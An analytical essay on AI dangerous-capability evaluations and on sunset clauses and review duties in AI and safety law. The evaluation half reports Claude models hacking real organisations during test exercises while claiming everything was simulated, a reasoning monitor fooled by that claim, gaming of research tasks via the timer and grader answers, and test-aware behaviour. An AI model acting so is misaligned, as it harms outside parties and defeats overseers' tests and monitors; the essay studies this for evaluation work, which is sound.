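Most tests for dangerous abilities support an argument like this:

1. A model that could cause a certain harm would have to be able to do a certain task.
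2. This model can't do the task.
3. So this model can't cause the harm.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's report on its tests of that model, uses the term "rule-out" evaluation for a test of whether a model can do a task that a particular harm would require. For example, the task might be working out why a virology experiment failed, and the harm might be helping a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities are rule-out evaluations. A model that passes one isn't necessarily dangerous, since the harm may require many other abilities, but the test can no longer rule the danger out. A "rule-in" evaluation is harder to pass, and a model that passes has shown signs of the dangerous ability itself.

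Some safety evaluations are used to argue that a model can't cause a particular harm because it fails at a related task. This argument works only if causing the harm requires that task, the model performs as well as it can on the test, the test resembles real use, and the score still reflects changes in ability.

Evaluations often test tasks that may not be necessary to cause the harm. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) gives the example of ProtocolQA, in which a model looks for errors that the test's creators have inserted into published laboratory protocols. Someone who wants to misuse a protocol could look up the correct version, so a model that can't find the errors might still be useful to them.

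A model may also score below its real ability because it refuses, holds back or lacks good tools. To keep refusals from hiding an ability, Anthropic tests versions of its models without the usual safety training. Anthropic noticed that such a version of Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, but judged the effect too small to matter. Tools can make a much bigger difference. In a test of speeding up computer code, Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Only the second result passed the 300-fold mark, which Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work.

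An evaluation becomes less like real use when people start to use models differently. A set of written questions is reasonably similar to a chatbot's work, but not very similar to the work of an agent that operates alone for a day with access to other computers. An evaluation also can't distinguish a more dangerous model from its predecessor once every new model scores close to 100 percent.

### A virology test and a hacking test

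The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory work, often from images. It is meant to use questions whose answers aren't on the internet. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic uses that figure as its threshold.

Cybench is a public set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions. In each, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The table shows the results Anthropic reported for three Claude models on the two tests. The Cybench figures are for a single attempt at each challenge.

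| Model | Released | Virology test | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 40% | 60% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 79% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48% | 93% |

Cybench became saturated in about five months, meaning that its scores no longer separated models. Opus 4.6 solved every challenge when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in hacking, and its staff had seen the model do things that the tests didn't capture. Its safety framework set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so the result didn't automatically trigger any action. The company still added faster misuse detection and said it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time.

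The virology test is still far from saturated. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in April 2026 and Mythos 5 scored 56 percent in June, against 47 percent for Opus 4.8. The test can therefore still distinguish between models, but by the time of the first row, when Sonnet 4.5 scored well above the experts, it could no longer serve its original purpose of ruling out danger.

Anthropic had already faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, although they didn't think the tests gave strong evidence that amateurs could now make a bioweapon. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic treated a new model as dangerous in this respect unless it had compelling evidence otherwise.

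Reversing the burden of proof is sensible when a test can no longer show safety. But the filters that stop a would-be attacker can also block a legitimate biologist. The reversal also leaves the virology test with little influence on the decision, because a high score only confirms what the company would have assumed anyway.

Other developers' models have made similar progress. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge tests, OpenAI's model beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a speaker described many such tests as "pretty much saturated" but stressed how uncertain people still are about what the models can actually do.

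### What developers use when the scores run out

Trials with people are the main alternative for biology. In one of Anthropic's trials, PhD-level biologists write a protocol for producing a difficult virus, some with a model's help. Graders check for 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Fewer errors by the biologists who had help mean the model is more helpful, and so more dangerous.

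Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important sign of growing ability. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better represented the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. Two months after the change, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which was below the old threshold but well above the new one.

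The new threshold is easier to defend than its timing might suggest. If all 18 errors are equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 errors means a 25 percent chance of each, and the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6 percent. An average of 1.8 gives 0.9¹⁸, or 15 percent. Real errors surely aren't independent, so these figures are only rough. The new threshold is much closer to the point where a protocol might work. But Anthropic had described the old one as a signal of increasing ability, and an early warning should come before the protocols work, so it could have kept both thresholds.

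These trials are also small and hard to compare. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, and participants in earlier rounds had between two and four days. Opus 4.6 users made more errors than Opus 4.5 users, but they had one day less to work.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace rare expertise came from an exercise on protecting crops from disease. Anthropic reported that two of three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if expertise made no difference, so the result is suggestive at best. The exercise still tests the real concern much more directly than a multiple-choice test does.

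Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests for the risk that models will automate AI research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the last five. All of them had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this.

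Some of the five had given inconsistent answers, so there was a reason to call them. But nobody seems to have asked the other eleven whether they had also misunderstood the question. Checking only the answers that suggest danger tends to make a model look safer. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that, for a later model, "the autonomy evals are fully saturated and they're going on vibes".

That is a little harsh, because Anthropic also looks at whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress. It found no sustained doubling for Mythos 5, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment after outside testing. But this measure can confirm an acceleration only after it has begun.

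### The incidents during cybersecurity tests

Tests of knowledge don't show what an agent will do given tools and many hours to use them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) of SecureBio, writing in *SecureBio AI*, describe moving from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful abilities. SecureBio therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long practical tasks as well as questions. Agents can also do harm during the test itself, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

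Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions for each exercise stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

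In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because its name matched that of the exercise's fictional target, even though the model recognised that the company was real. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from that point.

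Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

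Two assumptions had failed. The hacking exercises were safe to run only on an isolated network, but the network wasn't isolated. Anthropic's audits of its models' behaviour were meant to cover representative situations, but none had included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. The company admits that its testing before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

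Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

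The company also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1 percent of what Mythos 5 did, because it depended on the model's account of its situation being true, and the model wrongly claimed that everything was simulated. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half.

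### When a model recognises the test

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. If they behave better when they detect a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would seriously misbehave in use. A test catches 90 percent of models that would misbehave and never flags a good one, so a pass lowers that chance to about 1 percent. But if models that would misbehave recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave perfectly when they do, the test catches only 18 percent of them. A pass then lowers the chance of misbehaviour only to about 8 percent, though the developer would publish the same clean result.

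When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a bad result can also be hard to interpret. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, and ran it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. A model that attacks a company because it has correctly identified the company as fake is less worrying than one that uses the idea as an excuse, as Mythos 5 did in the real incident. A simulation can't easily distinguish the two.

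Developers can make their tests more realistic, but that gets harder as models get better at noticing flaws. For example, some of the messages in Anthropic's simulations were written by an AI and read that way. In an experiment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and then repeated its audits of the model. A more basic precaution is to keep monitoring models after testing, as Anthropic now does for nearly all of its internal use of agents.

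### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A safety benchmark may measure something other than safety, even without deception by the models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and training compute. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher safety score, and present a gain in general ability as progress on safety.

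This objection matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave. Scores on a test of dangerous knowledge should rise with general ability, since that ability is part of what makes a model dangerous. Even in tests of behaviour, some correlation with ability is harmless, because a model that understands a question better may really give a safer answer.

The tests that Anthropic built after the incidents suggest that a more capable model doesn't automatically get a better or worse safety score. In simulated tasks that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the three, in none. The results cover only one company's models on a test it had just designed, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order of the models.

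Some behaviour tests aren't sensitive enough to detect differences that matter, even when scores have room to rise or fall. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with exercises that taught it to accept failure instead of getting around an obstacle, and another without them. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two, within the range it had seen between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable. It now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

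Biology tests have a different gap, because many of them are automatically graded questions, which can't test whether someone has the manual skill to do the laboratory work or can get into a suitable laboratory. Those are the obstacles that sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasise. Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies and found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They suspect that the sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and think that trials in real laboratories would be needed to settle the matter.

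Outsiders often can't judge whether an evaluation's assumptions still hold because companies publish too little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against a reporting standard and recommended more openness where they gave too little detail. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could learn something from a detailed biology test, but Ho and Berg point out that companies also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

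### Retirements and replacements

Anthropic has retired some tests, kept others for a different purpose, and added new ones:

| Test | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests that Opus 4.5 saturated | Left them out for Opus 4.6 | They could rule the danger neither out nor in |
| AI research tasks with a maximum score | Stopped reporting them with Mythos Preview | They didn't separate recent models |
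| AI research tasks with no maximum score | Kept them, but not as evidence of safety | Comparison with earlier models |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Kept the old scores and added two new ones | The new scores separate recent models better |
| Hacking exercise with no permitted solution | Added it after the incidents | Earlier tests had missed this situation |

Anthropic's handling of the RNA task is probably the best model for other tests. It continued to base its original benchmarks on the old scores, which human participants had also received, and used the new scores to detect finer differences.

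Hacking tests are changing fastest. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, had released a new benchmark in late June for tasks such as reaching a restricted network. According to Stanford's annual AI Index, which Axios quoted, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was reporting results on several newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These will presumably saturate too, so replacing tests has become a regular part of developing models.

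### The case for keeping an old test

A test that no longer rules out danger can still reveal changes in a model. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to discontinue its automated AI research tasks, but it ran some of them again on Mythos Preview for comparison. The model cheated in two ways the company hadn't seen before in these tests. In one task, it moved the work to where the timer wasn't running, and in another, it found the grader's answers and trained on them.

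Old tests can also show that a newer model has become worse at something, sometimes for a mundane reason. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, down from Mythos Preview's 0.81 and just below Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. It did not conclude that the model was less dangerous, although someone looking only at the threshold would have.

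Scores can be compared over time only if the test stays the same. *Section 3*, a set of unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists Cybench scores of 89 percent for Opus 4.5 and 100 percent for Opus 4.6, compared with the 79 and 93 percent that Anthropic had published two months earlier. The two sets of scores came from different selections of challenges. A graph combining them would show progress that came partly from the change in challenges.

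The strongest reason to keep saturated tests is that less capable models matter too. A test that is trivial for Opus 4.6 may still distinguish between small models that anyone can download, and users can remove the safeguards from those models. In 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biology tests from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or xAI. Running an old question set would be an inexpensive way to start, and a low score would still be reassuring.

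Running an old test takes little effort, so the main danger is that people misread the result. A customer's checklist can still require a test after its developer has stopped believing in it, as happened with password expiry, and a regulator may see "passed" beside a test that no current model could fail. Developers could prevent much of this by stating beside each score whether the test still counts as evidence of safety and what result would change their decision.

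## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Writing down the reason for a requirement helps only if somebody later checks whether it still applies. Lawmakers try to make this happen through expiry dates, compulsory reviews and powers to amend. Of these, an expiry date seems the surest way to remove a rule that nobody defends, but Congress has also let safety laws with very wide support expire without deciding that the hazard had gone.

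### What happens if nobody acts

A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review duty requires an official to examine a rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force whatever the official concludes. A power to amend lets an official change part of a law without new legislation, often with no deadline.

| Provision | If nobody acts | Who must act for the rule to survive |
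|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Whoever can renew it, usually the legislature |
| Review duty | The rule continues and the review is overdue | Nobody |
| Power to amend | The rule continues unchanged | Nobody |

The default matters because legislatures are busy and may neglect a rule. If they do, a review duty leaves the rule in force even when it is useless, while a sunset clause lets it lapse even when it is useful. Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. Nobody would have suffered if the requirement for a "No Smoking" switch on airliners had expired in 2000. If the requirement for fire extinguishers in lavatory bins had expired, it might have taken years, and a fire, for people to realize why it was needed.

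### A chemical-security programme that lapsed

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began to regulate security at chemical sites to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them on site. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the programme worked. About 45,000 US sites made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, and DHS classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for things such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a site to fix any problems they found.

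The programme depended on an authorisation with an expiry date. HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reported that Congress had extended it four times with support from both parties. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. On July 26, shortly before the summer recess, opponents in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The authorisation expired on July 28.

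In a speech on the day of the blocked motion, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky argued that the programme burdened businesses, kept newcomers out of the industry and duplicated the work of other agencies. The complaint about duplication had some basis. In 2021 GAO had compared the programme with eight others and found that six had overlapping requirements at certain sites. It also found possible gaps, because the law excluded some sites. Those findings were good reasons to trim parts of the programme and extend others, but by the last week of July the Senate could, in practice, only keep the whole programme or let it lapse.

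DHS then stopped inspecting sites and enforcing the standards. Companies no longer had to follow their security plans or report which chemicals they held, so the government could no longer find out which sites were high-risk. Most companies can maintain a fence without being told to, but they need the government to check their staff against its terrorist watchlist. The officials and companies that GAO interviewed called the loss of these checks the most serious.

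The programme had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. Vetting cost the government about $500,000 a year for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting what companies spent. The value of the 13 matches is hard to judge, because being on a watchlist doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. But the annual cost was less than the $675,000 assumed earlier for the ashtrays on US airliners, and the possible disaster is much larger. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site that uses high-risk chemicals.

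Three years later the programme hasn't returned. GAO recommended that DHS work out a way for companies to vet staff voluntarily, but DHS rejected the recommendation, saying it no longer has the legal framework the programme relied on. A separate voluntary scheme was supposed to offer sites free advice and assessments, but cuts in 2025 reduced chemical security staff from 214 to 52, and most on-site assessments have stopped.

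GAO has little evidence on the effects of the lapse. It interviewed six companies and three trade associations, whose views it says can't be generalised to the whole industry. The officials who ran the programme naturally thought well of it, but they have never formally assessed what happened when it ended. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators look at the evidence, but this one has made that harder, because when GAO asked for the old inspection data, the agency no longer kept them in a form that auditors could readily use.

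### The cyber-threat law and its repeated deadlines

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they tell the government or one another about cyber threats. Congress set the law to expire after ten years. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CNAS, explains that the expiry date was meant to make legislators debate these protections and keep the law up to date.

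The law expired on September 30, 2025, and was not renewed for six weeks. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* reported that Congress renewed it on November 12, in the bill that ended a federal government shutdown, but only until January 30. It lapsed again briefly before Congress extended it to the end of September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that another short-term measure moved the expiry date to December 11.

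Hardly anyone in this dispute wants the law to end. Rand Paul, who now chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, will support a long renewal only if Congress also forbids officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, as calling Paul "the impediment". The law and the DHS agency that Paul objects to share the initials CISA, and Peters has accused him of confusing the two. The expiry date let Paul bargain for an amendment that, whatever its merits, has little to do with whether companies should be able to warn each other about attacks.

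Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the law for another ten years. The groups argued that defenders need to share information faster because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. The House had included a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not.

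According to CNAS, the lapses slowed information sharing but didn't cause it to collapse. The security chief of a health-sector information network saw companies become less willing to share with the government, and a software trade group reported that members were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. None of these sources gives a count of what companies shared before and after the lapses. Newcomers have more reason to wait than established members, who probably keep sharing out of habit and trust.

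Daniel thinks the law needs updating, for instance to cover attempts to copy AI models by distillation, and he asked for a medium-length renewal to give legislators time to do this. The expiry date was supposed to prompt this kind of revision, but legislators have so far made none in more than a year of deadlines.

### Utah's AI act

Utah's experience is more encouraging. In March 2024 Utah became the first US state to pass a law specifically on generative AI, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. The act was set to be repealed on May 1, 2025, a year after it took effect. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test products under temporarily relaxed rules. It also required people in licensed occupations to tell customers at the start of any interaction that they were dealing with generative AI.

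Legislators moved the repeal date to July 1, 2027. One of the bills that did this, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), changes nothing else, so they could have extended the act without reconsidering it. They also narrowed its disclosure rules in a companion bill. According to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025), licensed businesses now have to disclose their use of AI unprompted only in "high-risk" interactions, in which the AI collects sensitive data and gives advice that could affect a major personal decision. An automated text about a dental appointment no longer requires unprompted disclosure. In other interactions, a business has to disclose only when a customer clearly asks. A business that discloses throughout every conversation is protected from enforcement.

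The sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, said that the original wording covered many businesses whose use of AI was unlikely to cause significant harm. The correction came within a year and looks like what supporters of sunset clauses hope for, but it is less clear that the expiry date caused it. Legislatures often fix new laws that have no expiry date, and Utah changed the duties of its AI office again in 2026, more than a year before the next repeal date. A year was too short to learn much about whether disclosure protects anyone. Cullimore objected to the breadth of the text, which a careful reader could have spotted before the law took effect.

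The date seems to cover only part of the law. Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists the chapter that contains the office and its laboratory, but not the newer chapter with the disclosure duties. If legislators do nothing in 2027, Utah may keep the duties and lose the people who study them. That would be a pity, because the office is the most unusual part of the scheme. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes officials supervising companies' trials to work out where the state needs more regulation.

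### Review duties in Europe and California

The EU AI Act has no general expiry date. As adopted in 2024, its Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses. Every four years, starting in August 2028, the Commission must also evaluate subjects such as transparency duties and the system of supervision. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary, but the Act stays in force if it proposes none.

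California's SB 53 imposes a narrower duty on a shorter cycle. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend which models and developers the law should cover. The first recommendations aren't due until January 2027, and the first of the EU's four-yearly reports is due more than a year after that, so neither system can be judged by its results yet.

The Commission can change its compute threshold but has no deadline for doing so, because the yearly check in Article 112 covers other parts of the Act. California's department does have a deadline, but it cannot make changes itself.

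SB 53 does give its reviewers useful evidence. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of developers' incident reports every year from 2027. If the incidents mostly involve models just above the threshold, or if developers voluntarily report several incidents involving models below it, the Department of Technology will have better grounds for a recommendation than developers' complaints about the threshold.

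### Do scheduled reviews change anything?

The United States has required scheduled reviews of some regulations since 1980. Under section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency must review a rule within ten years if the rule has "a significant economic impact upon a substantial number of small entities", mainly small businesses. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints the agency has received, whether the rule overlaps with others, and how much technology has changed. A conscientious reviewer would find many requirements that have outlived their reasons.

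But the Act doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", and an agency that decides a rule falls short of either doesn't have to review it. GAO has repeatedly found that agencies interpret these terms differently. The test also selects rules that are costly to small firms, which aren't necessarily the outdated ones. The "No Smoking" switch requirement mostly inconvenienced large airlines, so it may never have qualified for review.

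GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) looked at nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of various kinds between 2001 and 2006. The agencies reported that reviews they had chosen to do led to further action more often than reviews the law required. That is partly to be expected, since an agency chooses to review a rule when it already suspects a problem. A compulsory review that confirms a good rule isn't wasted. Still, the finding suggests that staff who must review every rule on a list will spend much of their time on rules that nobody doubts.

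Reviewers also need new evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched US health, safety and environmental regulation for programmes that both revise their rules as knowledge improves and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found five among 32 candidates. This was an initial survey, so the proportion may not hold for regulation in general, and it doesn't show that the five have better rules. But it suggests that governments rarely provide for both review and research.

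The US does both for air quality. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main pollution standards every five years, and public money funds research on how pollution affects health. The EPA has often missed the deadline, but campaigners can sue when it does, and courts have ordered it to finish. Neither Article 112 nor SB 53 has an obvious equivalent remedy for an overdue report.

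In April 2025, President Trump tried a harsher way of enforcing reviews by ordering several agencies, including the EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to add expiry dates to many of their energy rules. Existing rules would end after about a year unless the agency invited comments on their costs and benefits and then extended them, for up to five years at a time. The executive order couldn't repeal any rules by itself, because each agency had to amend its regulations to add the dates.

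This would make reviews hard to ignore, but the wrong people would suffer when one was missed. If a nuclear regulator ran out of time to review a safety rule, its staff would have less to enforce, and people living near a reactor would bear the risk. Automatic expiry also fits badly with the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on airbags, which requires an agency to give reasons when it removes a safeguard, because a rule that lapses when nobody renews it ends without a stated reason.

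### When the technology changes faster than the calendar

Suppose that AI models' abilities change enough to matter every four months, at the end of April, August and December. A regulator starts a three-month review of its rule every January, so the revised rule takes effect at the start of April. It is up to date until the end of April and out of date for the other 11 months. If the review took four months, the rule would never be up to date.

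The regulator could instead start a review whenever abilities change, or it could work faster. The table shows how many months of each year the rule would be up to date.

| When the review starts | Review takes three months | Review takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Every January | 1 month | 3 months |
| After each change | 3 months | 9 months |

In this example, a faster review helps exactly as much as a better trigger, and the regulator needs both to keep the rule up to date for most of the year. A four-year cycle would let 12 changes pass between reviews. "Up to date" is a strict standard, though, and a rule that is one change behind may still work well enough. A duty to report serious incidents goes out of date much more slowly than a pass mark on a hacking test, so a regulator could sensibly keep the duty in law and put the pass mark in guidance that it can change within weeks.

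A review held after each change has an event trigger, while a yearly review has a calendar trigger. Several kinds of event could trigger reviews of AI safety rules.

| Event | What it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New models all score near the maximum on a test | The test no longer separates them | Tests that were never relevant to the danger |
| A regulator grants many similar exemptions | The reason for the rule may have gone | Useless rules that are easy to obey |
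| An incident or near miss | A safeguard or an assumption has failed | Dangers that haven't yet caused any harm |

An event trigger works only if somebody has to notice the event and respond. OpenAI, for example, left its promised framework update until a model was about to reach the Critical threshold. A company may also be slow to announce that its test is saturated if the next test is likely to be harder. A safer trigger is a number, fixed in advance, that outsiders can check, such as three new models in a row scoring above 95 percent or ten exemptions granted for the same reason. The ten-exemption trigger would surely have prompted a review of the "No Smoking" switch requirement long before the 57th exemption.

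US transport safety has a good version of the incident trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't write the rules, so it has no past decisions of its own to defend. The Department of Transportation can refuse the board's recommendations, but it must reply formally to each one within 90 days. The United States has no such investigator for AI incidents, and in 2026 the fullest accounts of what went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI came largely from the companies themselves.

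Even if events can trigger a review, a rule also needs scheduled reviews, because only somebody reading the whole rule would find a harmless leftover requirement, such as the timing of the lavatory announcement. A sensible arrangement would be to review the whole rule every few years, and to review any part sooner if an event calls it into question.

### The price of a deadline

Every renewal can fail by accident, so frequent renewals make a lapse more likely. If each renewal has a 5 percent chance of failing, a law that needs renewing every year has a 40 percent chance of lapsing at least once in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One that needs renewing every five years has a chance of about 10 percent. The 5 percent assumption may be too low for Congress, which renewed the chemical-security programme four times but failed to renew it a fifth time.

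Frequent deadlines also leave too little time for the reviews they are meant to prompt. CNAS points out that in April 2026 Congress renewed Section 702, a major surveillance law, for ten days and then for another 45. Ten days is too short to reconsider such a law seriously. Companies meanwhile have to decide whether to hire staff and buy equipment for a requirement that may expire before they are ready. Those that wait may save money, which rewards them for not preparing.

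Each renewal also invites lobbying, and the outcome depends on who notices. The cyber-threat law has the support of 35 business groups because it gives companies something they want. A safeguard that costs companies money and protects the public is harder to renew, because each of the 89 million people near chemical sites has only a small reason to write to a senator, and most have probably never heard of the programme. Lobbying doesn't always make a rule worse, since regulated companies often know best which parts of it are pointless. But an expiry date helps a rule's opponents, because they can end the rule by delaying its renewal.

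A sunset clause is therefore most suitable when a lapse would do little harm, or when the danger comes from the power itself, as with emergency powers that a government might abuse. It is a poor choice for a safeguard against a rare disaster. Legislators who want the pressure of a deadline could set an expiry date only for the detail that goes out of date fastest, and not for the duty itself. A law's compute threshold could expire after two years, for example, and if nobody had confirmed or replaced it by then, the duties would apply to any model the regulator designates. Many developers would dislike giving a regulator that much discretion, so they would have a strong reason to press for a new number in time, and they couldn't escape the duties by stalling.
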